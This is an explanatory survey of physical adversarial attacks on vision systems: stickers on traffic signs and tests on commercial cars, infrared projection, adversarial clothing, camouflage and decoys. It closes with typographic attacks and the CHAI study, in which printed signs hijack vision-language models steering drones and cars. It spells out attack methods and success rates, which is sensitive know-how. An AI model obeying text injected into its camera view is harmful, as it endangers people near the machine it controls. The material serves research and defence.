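The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 everywhere else, so the pattern stays on chosen parts of the sign. The first term keeps the pattern small, λ sets the weight of that term, and P(δ) penalises colours a printer can't produce. In the last term, each xᵢ is a different view of the sign, and Tᵢ moves, tilts and scales the pattern to fit that view. The loss L is low when the network f gives the label t the attacker wants, here "speed limit 45".

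Averaging over many views makes the pattern robust. A fine detail that fools the network from five feet away but blurs at forty does little to lower the average loss, so the optimiser is unlikely to keep it. It favours features that push the network towards the wrong label from every position. The team used real photographs of signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and added artificial changes in brightness, cropping and position. Researchers call the general method *expectation over transformation*, and most later attacks on physical objects use some version of it.

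The team had built the target network and knew all its parameters, so this was a white-box attack. They photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, some as much as 60 degrees to the side. The network read a speed limit in all 15 pictures, though with only 37% to 79% confidence. The researchers then filmed the sign while driving towards it from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph. They checked every tenth frame, and the network read a speed limit in 84.8% of them. A second network, trained mainly on German signs, gave the wrong speed limit from 80% of the fixed positions and in 87.5% of the frames. Stickers that spelled "LOVE" and "HATE" succeeded less often, from 67% of the fixed positions.

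### From cropped pictures to whole street scenes

Both networks were classifiers, which label a picture already cropped to the sign. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped every picture by hand. A car needs a *detector*, which searches a whole street scene, draws a box around anything that might be a sign, and labels what is in the box.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. The result was so clear that the researchers saw no point in testing it for statistical significance.

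They suspected that the cropping had made the attack look more robust than it was. Cropping tightly around a sign and resizing the result to a standard 32 by 32 pixels makes near and far signs look much the same, which removes most of the variation the pattern was supposed to survive. A detector's boxes are never that exact, so the pattern would appear in a slightly different place in each one. Detectors also process larger images and can use what surrounds the sign. Eykholt and colleagues later tried cropping their pictures partly at random. The first network then read the sign as the intended speed limit 70% of the time and misread it in some way 90% of the time, so the careful cropping had helped but didn't fully explain their success.

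Lu and colleagues also had a more theoretical doubt. A network that labels ordinary pictures accurately can't make many errors on them, so the pictures that fool it must be rare. They asked why, then, a network would misread the same pattern across a whole range of distances and angles. The network might have learned from its training pictures to treat different views of an object alike, even when it was wrong about the object, or the cropping might have removed the differences between the views. They preferred the second explanation and concluded that nobody had yet shown that a physical pattern could fool a detector.

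That had changed by December 2017. Eykholt's group had adapted its method to attack YOLO, and three of the four sceptics had published their own adversarial examples that fooled detectors. These results make the first explanation more plausible, at least for some patterns. The sceptics were still right to distinguish classifiers from detectors, and the same problem arose again when researchers moved from testing detectors to testing whole cars.

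### Four cars on a car park roof

Researchers now mostly study two kinds of attack on sign detectors. A *hiding attack* makes a detector miss a real object, and an *appearing attack* makes it report one that isn't there. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found six published attacks of these kinds that had worked in the physical world using printed patterns. Only two of the six studies had tested their attacks on a commercial car. Each tested one car model, which one study did not identify, and tried each attack once.

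Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they call C1 to C4. All four are from a list of five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but the researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four. C1 reads stop signs, C3 and C4 read speed limit signs, and C2 reads both, so there were five functions to attack.

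The team chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred from one research model to another: the detector version of the sticker method from Eykholt's group, a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues. It had no access to the cars' software, so it developed each attack on two public detectors and hoped it would transfer to the cars. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions made 30 combinations. The team tested each combination in three drives across the roof of a car park, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. It counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it.

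| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Stop sign, C1 | Stop sign, C2 | Speed limit, C2 to C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group | 18.9% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. In the other two, different patterns hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Overall, 6.67% of the runs succeeded, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One of the two successful patterns came from the method with the lowest transfer rate of the three. The method with the highest rate, which had fooled the unidentified car in its own paper, fooled none of these four cars. The published transfer rates were therefore a poor guide to what would happen on a car.

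Poor copies of the attacks probably didn't cause the failures. None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Against the original target models, two of the rebuilt attacks came within about three percentage points of their published success rates, and the third did much better than its published rate. However, an attack that hid a sign half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight, so a few of the 28 failures may be attacks that sometimes work.

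The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car that the five brands sold, while the team tested one model from each of four brands.

### Signs that a car remembers

One reason for the low success rate may be a feature that Wang and colleagues found in three of the cars and call *spatial memorization*. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, and waited for up to a minute before driving past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 still displayed the sign every time. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the spot.

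It makes sense for a driver, since a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view of it. It also changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose that a car has n separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and that an attack succeeds at each one with probability p, independently of the others. If the car detects a hidden sign even once, it remembers the sign and the attack has failed. Hiding must therefore succeed every time:

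P(hide) = pⁿ

A false sign has to fool the car only once, because the car will remember that too. The attack fails only if it fails at all n chances, so

P(appear) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five chances, the two kinds of attack come out very differently:

| Success at each chance | Hiding, n = 5 | Appearing, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41.0% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 99.999% |

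Earlier studies usually reported the share of video frames in which an attack worked, which amounts to reporting p. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over the frames, and an attack that works in 84.8% of them would nearly always win such a vote. If the car remembers signs, a hiding attack has to worry about the other 15.2%. (Theirs was a third kind of attack, which turned one sign into another, and there the outcome also depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one.)

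Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to measurements of printed attacks on research models. With full access to the target model, the method from Eykholt's group hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It worked almost perfectly at 20 to 30 metres but only 10% of the time at 5 to 10 metres, so the car would still have detected the sign as it got closer. After allowing for memory, the estimated success rate fell to 6.6%. For attacks transferred from another model, the average over the three methods fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. When transferred, Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack reached an estimated 64.2%, compared with 12.4% for their hiding attack.

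The number of chances, n, depends on speed. If a car can detect a sign from a distance d, drives at speed v and needs a time t to register the sign, then n is about d/(v·t). If d is 30 metres and t is one second, a car at 5 mph has about 13 chances, while a car at 25 mph has fewer than three. With p at 90%, the hiding attack would succeed 24% of the time at the lower speed and 75% at the higher. The car park's speed limit may therefore have made the cars look safer than they would be on a road.

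The independence assumption is also too simple, because a pattern that fools a detector from 20 metres away will often fool it from 19. The more strongly the outcomes are correlated, the closer both formulas come to p. C2, for example, stores a stop sign in memory after detecting it for one second, and the test runs began about 50 metres away, which is roughly 22 seconds of driving at 5 mph. Two patterns kept the sign hidden throughout the approach in three runs out of three. If a pattern had an independent 90% chance of working in each second, it would have had only a 12% chance of hiding the sign for even 20 seconds.

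Memory doesn't seem to explain every failure, either. C1 no longer retained a detected stop sign after 20 seconds, the shortest wait the team tried, yet all six patterns still failed against it. Its detector may differ too much from the public ones for an attack to transfer, but nobody outside the company can check. The team didn't try appearing attacks on the cars, so the more worrying half of its theory has less evidence from real vehicles.

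### Infrared light, generated images and false wear

Stickers stay on a sign after the attacker has left, and anyone can see them. Newer attacks try to avoid one or both problems. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues shone an infrared torch through a printed transparent film onto a traffic sign (*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented in February 2026). People can't see infrared light, but many camera sensors detect it, and carmakers often leave out the filter that would block it because the filter makes the camera worse in the dark. The equipment cost less than $50.

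This attack also relies on simulated views. The optimiser varied the viewing angle by up to 35 degrees, the lightness by up to 20%, and the position of the projection by up to five pixels, and shrank the sign to as little as 18 pixels across. With a stationary camera in a car park, the patterns succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the goal. From a car moving at 10 or 30 km/h, they worked in 80% to 99% of frames.

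These figures need the same correction as the sticker results. At 30 km/h, the projected patterns hid a sign in 85.7% of frames over a 30-metre approach lasting 3.6 seconds. If the car needed one second to register a sign and then remembered it, the attack's success rate over the whole approach would be about 57% by the simple formula.

Daylight is a bigger obstacle, because it makes the torch's light harder to see. In the team's simulations, the attack made models misread a German stop sign as a chosen speed limit 76% of the time in near darkness, at 10 lux, but only 1% of the time at 5,000 lux. The physical tests went up to about 1,100 lux. Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on their sunny roof, so the attack is suited to dusk, deep shade or indoor car parks. Zimmer and colleagues tested it on openly available models and two separate cameras, but not on a commercial car.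 They reported their findings to Mercedes, Tesla and the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, among others.

They also propose a defence. The projected squares add edges to a sign, so they had a second model count the separate shapes in the picture and reject any sign with too many. This cut the attack's success rate to about 2% when the camera stood still and 25% when it moved. An attacker who knew about the count would look for simpler patterns, and the team's simulations suggest that some of these could still fool the sign reader. With at most 16 squares, the attack on the German stop sign worked 59% of the time, compared with 69% with up to 192.

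Attackers can also use image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions, to make a picture that a detector will take for a road sign but people won't. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 83.3% in physical tests across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and types of sign. Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both this study and the tests with the four cars. This is an appearing attack, so a car's memory should help it succeed. The abstract doesn't mention any commercial car, so the 83.3% can't be compared with the 6.67% from the car park roof. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier study with generated images included a Tesla.

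Attackers can also disguise a pattern as damage. Eykholt and colleagues printed a poster that covered the whole stop sign and made it look faded, and the first network they tested read it as a speed limit in every test, stationary or moving. Zimmer and colleagues mention later attacks that imitate shadows, snow and weathering, but consider many of them easy to spot because the patterns look unnatural. The faded poster was never tested on a commercial car, and the two detectors that Lu and colleagues tried recognised it as a stop sign.

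### Roadside advertisements and driving models

Some researchers are building driving systems around vision-language models. These systems may describe the road, explain what matters and recommend an action. An attacker doesn't have to tamper with a sign, because anything in view might influence their output.

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three research systems of this kind, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the driving simulator CARLA. In one scene, a car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian walks across, and the patch fills an advertising panel on a bus shelter. In the other, a car drives along a motorway at 85 km/h with a concrete barrier on its right, and the patch is on a billboard. The patches contain no readable instructions, unlike the signs with written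 commands discussed later.

The attack was black-box. The researchers started with a patch of random noise, tried small random changes to it, and kept moving in the directions that brought the model's answer closer in meaning to a chosen sentence, such as advice to accelerate because the road was clear. Each patch took about 6,000 queries.

With a patch in view, the systems recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. On average, the longest unbroken run of bad advice in a test lasted 6.2 to 7.8 frames, taken half a second apart, or over three seconds, so averaging over a few frames would not help much. A car at 30 km/h travels 25 metres in three seconds.

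With the patch, the systems often failed to mention the pedestrian. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of frames without the patch and in 21.2% with it. LeapVAD, which has a component for picking out critical objects, still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames with the patch, but it recommended accelerating in 68.4%. Those two figures add up to 116.6%, so in at least 16.6% of frames it mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended accelerating. Better detection alone therefore wouldn't make such a system safe.

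The study used no commercial car, printed patch or real street. To make the patches robust, the researchers slightly varied their position, brightness and contrast, but they don't mention the changes in viewing angle, distance and rotation that Zimmer and colleagues also simulated. The success rate counts recommendations in single frames, so it is better evidence about how the three models reason than about how often a car would crash. The researchers cite earlier work as evidence that weaknesses found in simulation carry over to physical systems, but leave their own physical tests for later. Given how the sticker attacks performed on real cars, it would be unwise to assume that these patches would do as well on a real bus shelter.

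### What a result on a model says about a vehicle

Several steps separate a misread picture from an accident, and an attack can fail at each of them. The detector has to miss the sign in a whole scene, from every distance that matters, in that day's light. The car must not store the sign in its memory at any point as it approaches. It must then act on the mistake, which the tests with the four cars did not check, because they recorded only what appeared on the display and not whether the car braked. If a car only shows signs to its driver, the driver can still recognize the stop sign despite the stickers. If a car drives itself, a map or another sensor may contradict the camera, and the section on protecting systems discusses how much that helps.

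A high success rate on a research model is therefore weak evidence about any particular car. It shows that detectors of that type have a weakness that a printed pattern can exploit, but only a test on a given car can show whether that car shares it. The results for C2 show that a car can be vulnerable even when the published numbers look unpromising for an attacker. A software update may also change whether a car is vulnerable. Wang and colleagues told C2's manufacturer what they had found, and their results describe cars from 2023 and 2024.

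The 6.67% figure is an average for a random pattern tried against a random function, so it matters much less to an attacker than to a researcher. A patient attacker would rent a car, try a dozen patterns on an empty roof, and use only the one that worked. Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car for such testing. The pattern would probably also work on other cars of the same model with the same software. Human drivers would still see a stop sign with some graffiti on it, so nobody would have much reason to take it down.

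## Hiding people and aircraft from camera detectors

Detectors like those that find traffic signs can also find people in surveillance footage and aircraft in satellite images. Evading them requires a hiding attack, as with the stop signs, but people are harder to hide because they vary far more than signs do and rarely keep still.

### How a detector discards a person

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes an attack on YOLOv2, a detector that divides a picture into a grid of 32-by-32-pixel cells and predicts five boxes for each cell. A picture of 416 by 416 pixels therefore produces 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 boxes, however many people are in it. For each box, YOLOv2 predicts a position and size, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object), and a score for each class of object, such as "person" or "teddy bear".

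Nearly all of these boxes cover nothing of interest, so the software discards every box that scores below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the software multiplies the two kinds of score. A box around a pedestrian with an objectness of 0.9 and a person score of 0.95 scores 0.86, so the software keeps it. If something lowers the objectness to 0.4, the box scores 0.38 and the software discards it, even though the person score is still 0.95.

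An image classifier has to choose a label, so an attacker must make it choose a wrong one, but a detector can return nothing, as it would for an empty pavement. To hide a pedestrian this way, the attacker must suppress every box that covers the person, because a single remaining box can raise an alarm. The operator can make this harder by lowering the detector's confidence threshold, but that also causes more false alarms.

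### A square of cardboard

Thys and colleagues designed a printed patch, about 40 cm square, for a person to hold in front of the body. They kept the detector fixed and changed only the patch, looking for the pattern that minimised

L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_obj

The first term, L_nps, measures how far each pixel is from the nearest colour that a printer can produce. L_tv adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patterns over speckled ones. L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture, so the optimiser always works on the box with that score. The researchers set the weights α and β by experiment.

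They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians from a collection called Inria and pasted the current patch onto everyone it found. Like the designers of the traffic-sign stickers, they optimised over simulated views, varying the patch's angle, size, brightness and contrast. They also tried lowering the person score instead of the objectness, or the product of the two. On the test photographs, with a threshold of 0.4, the results were:

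| Patch on the person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Optimised to lower the person score | 77.6% |
| Optimised to lower the product of both scores | 39.3% |
| Optimised to lower the objectness score | 26.5% |

The unaltered photographs score 100% because the researchers used the detector's own results on them as the right answers. The best patch therefore removed almost three quarters of the original detections, while a square of noise removed 13%. Lowering the person score tended to make the detector classify the person as something else. One patch whose optimisation included this score looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

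This was a controlled experiment with a sensible comparison, but software pasted the patches onto the photographs. Thys and colleagues provide a video of the printed version and say it works "quite well", but they give no success rate. The person carrying the printed patch also had to hold it in the right place. Most of the failures in the test photographs came from patches that were not centred on the person.

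### From a patch to a whole outfit

*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2019 patch on a simulated person against YOLOv5, a later detector. The patch hid the person in only 12.6% of pictures, about as often as a random camouflage pattern did (12.8%). Repeating the patch across all of the clothing raised the figure to 62.1%. A larger pattern has more pixels for the optimiser to use, and some of it faces the camera whichever way the wearer turns.

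Large patterns also defeat many defences. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on shirts and trousers and filmed two people turning on the spot in the clothes. They attacked Faster R-CNN, the detector that the first stop-sign stickers had failed to fool. An outfit optimised against the ordinary detector hid its wearer in 96.1% of frames, but in only 5.5% against a version that had undergone adversarial training. An outfit optimised against the adversarially trained version hid its wearer from that version in 76.6% of frames. One outfit optimised against three versions of the detector at once hid its wearer in 96.1% of frames with no defence and in at least 64.8% against each of nine defences.

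Two of the nine defences, which search the picture for patches, gave exactly the same results as no defence for all four outfits in the study, probably because they had learned to look for something smaller than a person. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/128, which suggests a test of about 128 frames. That is enough to tell 5% from 77%, but with only two wearers, it is hard to judge how well the clothes would work on other bodies.

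Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of clothing in real scenes, reported in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. They attacked detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one, which many people assume are harder to fool. A printed colour pattern doesn't show up on a thermal camera, so they covered some of the pattern's 25 mm squares with aluminium film, which changes the heat radiation reaching the camera. Five volunteers wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, at different times of day, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from all sides. The researchers sampled 5,220 pairs of pictures from 116 videos.

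The optimised clothes hid their wearers in 61% to 79% of the pictures, depending on the detector, compared with 99% to 100% in simulation. The detectors also missed people in ordinary clothes 9% to 20% of the time, so the optimised clothes did not cause every miss. Clothes with a random pattern of colours and film did no better than ordinary ones, which means that the difference came from the optimisation rather than the strangeness of the outfit.

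These rates are for single pictures and, as with the stop signs, one detection may be enough to defeat the attack. At the average miss rate of 71%, a person would stay hidden through ten independent pictures about 3% of the time, and probably more often in real video, where neighbouring pictures are alike. Zhu and colleagues also counted a person as hidden if the detector's box scored below 0.6 or was slightly out of place, and an operator with a lower threshold would catch some of those people. Distance also weakened the attack in simulations by Wang, Long and colleagues, where their own pattern's success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres.

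### Why a pattern fails on another detector

An optimiser exploits whatever lowers the target detector's score, and another detector may not react to the same thing. For example, a patch that works by resembling a teddy bear is less likely to fool a detector whose training data had no teddy bear class. Detectors also differ in how they propose boxes, and the patch that Thys and colleagues made for YOLOv2 transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, which has a different design.

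Zhu and colleagues measured in simulation how well their patterns worked on detectors they weren't made for. A pattern made for a detector that merges the visible and thermal pictures partway through its network hid people from that detector every time, but hid them only 0.4% of the time from a pair of YOLOv11 detectors, one for each kind of picture. The pattern made for the YOLOv11 pair hid people from the merging detector 86.4% of the time. Perhaps a pattern that has to fool two separate networks relies on weaknesses less specific to one detector.

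A pattern made to fool one detector may also fail against another with a similar name. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a pattern for YOLOv8 that hid 66.9% of people from it in simulation and 78.7% from Mask R-CNN, a detector of a different type, but only 13.6% from YOLOv9.

An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use can optimise a pattern against several. When Zhu and colleagues optimised one against all their target detectors, it hid people from four other detectors between 76% and 99% of the time, again in simulation.

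### Weckert's shirt

In 2026 Simon Weckert, the artist with the handcart of phones, made *Digital Camouflage*, a shirt covered in blurred green and pink shapes. It was a response to a police camera system at Kottbusser Tor, a square in Berlin. He describes the system as software that sorts the behaviour of passers-by into normal and suspicious. He trained the pattern with open-source research software. He told Dezeen that he showed candidate patterns to a detector, measured how confidently it still found a person, and adjusted them until its confidence collapsed.

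The shirt has defeated YOLO, an open-source family of detectors, in demonstrations. When a reporter for 404 Media stood in front of a camera, the detector drew a green box marked "PERSON" around him. The box vanished when he held up the shirt and came back when he took it away. This is good evidence that the shirt can fool that model at that distance and in that light, but it doesn't show how often. Weckert says that results depend on the model, the distance and the light. He makes no claim about the Berlin system, which outsiders can't test and whose manufacturer the authorities keep secret.

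In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues against relying on such clothing, because there is no reason to trust it without serious testing, and even after testing, a new version of the software could undo the effect. The patterns in this section only interfere with detecting a person. They leave the face uncovered, and disguises that defeat facial recognition work differently.

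To a human, the shirt is "incredibly conspicuous", as Gizmodo puts it. This is because the optimiser can use any colours and shapes that lower the detector's score, however odd they look, unless the designer adds a term to the loss function for looking ordinary. A guard watching the video would notice the wearer first, so the shirt is useful only where nobody watches the video or where guards look only at what the software has flagged.

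Researchers working on military camouflage are trying to fool both people and detectors. Yan and colleagues want to hide soldiers from drones, and they point out that people easily notice patterns with unnatural colours. Their loss function therefore also rewards a pattern for matching military colours such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. This raised the pattern's colour similarity to its surroundings from 64.2% to 75.3%. They claim that this makes the wearer harder for people to spot, but report no test with human observers. When they used a drone to film one person in the printed clothes, the pattern still fooled several detectors. Their simulations placed the camera only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so they provide little evidence about how well the pattern would work against a drone directly overhead.

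Some of the *AdvTiles* researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. Their pattern also resembles ordinary camouflage. In a physical test on one detector, it hid the wearer more than 90% of the time from most angles. The 86.2% figure in their abstract comes from simulation. Both studies are controlled experiments on public detectors, and neither tested a system that an army uses.

### Somersaults and a cardboard box

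People can also evade a detector without optimising anything. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) summarises a case from the defence analyst Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to recognise people approaching a squad of soldiers. US Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, they had to touch the robot carrying the sensor without being detected.

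All eight Marines who tried to evade the camera detector succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root of DARPA told Scharre that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". Another held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he walked.

The system had learned what a person looks like from Marines who were walking. A somersaulting Marine was in plain view, but the training data didn't include that shape or movement. Scharre uses the term *distributional shift* for cases where a system trained on one kind of data has to interpret another. Weckert needed a detector's scores to design his shirt, because nobody can guess by eye which green and pink shapes will work. The Marines only had to guess what the engineers had left out, and they had been there while the engineers collected the data.

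The box shows a different weakness. It would have hidden the two Marines from a human sentry too, but the sentry would have become suspicious of a giggling box that was getting closer. The system relied on the appearance of a human body to detect somebody approaching, so it did not report a moving box.

This evidence is an anecdote from a DARPA official who was involved, retold in Scharre's book. The published accounts give no false alarm rate, threshold or number of attempts. Eight successes out of eight is also weak evidence of a near-perfect success rate, because if the attempts were independent, a true rate of 69% would still produce that result one time in twenty. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not represent what AI could do in 2023. A developer could add somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the next squad would then try something else.

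### Tyres on the wings

In the autumn of 2023, observers noticed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels air base, about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) favours the explanation that the tyres were meant to stop missiles from recognising the aircraft. Ukraine had begun using missiles with infrared cameras, which can compare the camera's image near the end of the flight with a stored library of targets. An aircraft with tyres on it may no longer match its entry in the library. Some thought instead that the tyres were physical protection against drones.

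In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion in Washington that if you put tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone presented this as official confirmation of Russia's purpose in doing this, but her quoted words describe the effect on computer vision models, and she used the example to make a point about training data. The Defense Post (2024) reports more cautiously that the tactic "likely aims" to confuse image-matching weapons.

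An official in her position may well have seen tests, so her remark carries some weight, but she gave no miss rate, model name or example of a missile that went astray. The general mechanism is plausible. Pictures of bombers taken from above mostly show clean wings, so rows of dark circles make the aircraft look unlike the training data, just as somersaults did with the Marines. Someone could have thought of this tactic without access to the missile's software.

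Tyres would not affect every weapon. In a September 2024 talk, Scharre described a Ukrainian drone he had seen tested. A human pilot chose the target, and the drone then kept a patch of pixels in the centre of its view until it hit. The drone used no sophisticated machine learning, so it had no learned representation of an aircraft for the tyres to disrupt.

Russia has also painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels. This appearing attack might work well alongside the tyres, because a painted bomber with a clean outline could match a stored picture better than a real one covered in rubber. It is not publicly known whether the silhouettes have misdirected any missile, and simple decoys may not work for long. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer fool anyone, because algorithms would discount it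 immediately. In his view, a decoy now has to imitate an aircraft's signature and the pattern of activity around it. A single photograph doesn't capture that activity, so a system that checks for it is harder to fool with paint.

Moore was concerned about how long the correction takes. She argued that soldiers who notice the tyres should be able to label new pictures themselves and retrain the model. If that took six months, the other side could replace the tyres with something else the next day, and the model would fail again.

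## Words in a scene that a model takes as orders

The stickers, shirts and tyres described so far mislead detectors through shape and colour. Many newer models can also read text, so an attacker can write something in the camera's view. This was a curiosity when it only affected image classification, but people now connect such models to robots, browsers and email accounts, where a few written words can change what the system does.

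### An apple labelled "iPod"

In March 2021, researchers at OpenAI put a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and the company's CLIP model identified it as an iPod. In another picture, a few dollar signs led the model to identify a poodle as a piggy bank, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

CLIP converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, and its training gives a picture and a matching caption similar lists. To classify a picture, it picks the candidate label whose list is closest to the picture's. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes units inside the network that respond to an idea in whatever form it appears. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. Writing a thing's name on a picture can therefore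 produce some of the same activity as the thing itself.

In ordinary photographs, the word written on an object is probably a good proxy for what the object is, since an object with "iPod" on it usually is an iPod. OpenAI called an attack that exploits this proxy a *typographic attack* and pointed out that it needs "no more technology than pen and paper", whereas an adversarial patch needs an optimiser. The contribution notes to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that it was learning to read and with proposing the attack.

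The weakness is common, though OpenAI considered it unique to CLIP, according to The Decoder. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM that tested 99 vision-language models on pictures with misleading text. Their accuracy fell by 26% on average, and text added by software had much the same effect as real handwriting.

### How a picture becomes part of the prompt

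CLIP can only choose a label, so the worst a note can do is make it choose the wrong one. A vision-language model answers in text, and that text may be a plan for a robot to carry out. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the process as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and a text encoder does the same for the typed prompt. The language model produces its answer from both series together. If the picture contains a sign reading "turn left", some of the picture's vectors carry much the same meaning as the typed words "turn left". Developers have trained the model to act on typed words, so it may act on the sign too.

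In *prompt injection*, an adversary places text in material a model reads, and the model follows that text as an instruction. Chatbots that read web pages and documents had this problem before robots did. For a model that uses a camera, the material can be anything in view.

Injected text can mislead a model with a false statement instead of an order. In one test by Burbano and colleagues, a drone was looking for a Santa Cruz Police Department patrol car. The attacker put the department's name on a civilian car, and the model reported that this was the patrol car. The text contained no instruction, so a rule to ignore instructions in pictures might not have covered it.

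### The search behind CHAI

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI". Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine. The attacker can put up a printed sign or a screen but can't touch the vehicle or its software. The attack is black-box, but the attacker knows the system prompt, the standing instructions the developer gives the model. This is a strong assumption, though Burbano and colleagues point out that such prompts often appear in documentation or leak. Knowing the prompt helps the attacker a great deal, because they can reuse its vocabulary on the sign.

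Holding up a sign with a command on it often doesn't work. In one scene, pedestrians were crossing in front of a car controlled by DriveLM, a research driving system, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its model. The system correctly stopped despite a sign reading "Proceed". When the researchers slightly changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the system chose to proceed.

They therefore searched for wording and appearance together. Let π stand for everything the attacker chooses about the sign, and let g(Iᵢ, π) be picture i with that sign in it. The attacker wants to

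maximise over π: Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = tᵢ ]

Here f is the whole model, tᵢ is the answer the attacker wants for picture i, and the bracket equals 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of pictures in which the sign produces that answer. As with the stop-sign stickers, a single design has to work across many views.

The attacker can't follow a gradient here, since the internals are hidden, and can't try everything either. With ten phrases and a free choice of colour for the letters and the background, there are about 3 × 10¹⁵ possible signs. The search has two stages:

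1. A language model proposes short phrases. The attacker tests each one on the target in a plain, high-contrast design and reports the result back, so that later proposals improve. This produces a short list of phrases.
2. A program draws random combinations of phrase and colours, tests them, and keeps the best. It then draws more often from the regions where those came from, and repeats until the draws concentrate around one design.

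Signs optimised over many pictures worked better on new pictures than signs optimised for just one. When Burbano and colleagues optimised a separate sign for each picture of a drone landing, the signs worked 84.4% of the time on the pictures they were made for but only 48.4% of the time on new ones. A sign optimised for the whole set worked 72.8% of the time on that set and 71.4% on new pictures.

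### What the signs achieved

The team tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, with and without a sign.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial tracking (simulated) | 0% | 92.0% | 14.5% | 92.5% |
| DriveLM (street photographs) | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
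| Drone landing (simulated) | 0% | 72.8% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Small robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robotic car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

These figures are from the revised paper. In the first version, they were 95.5% for tracking and 68.1% for landing with GPT-4o, and UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), uses those earlier figures.

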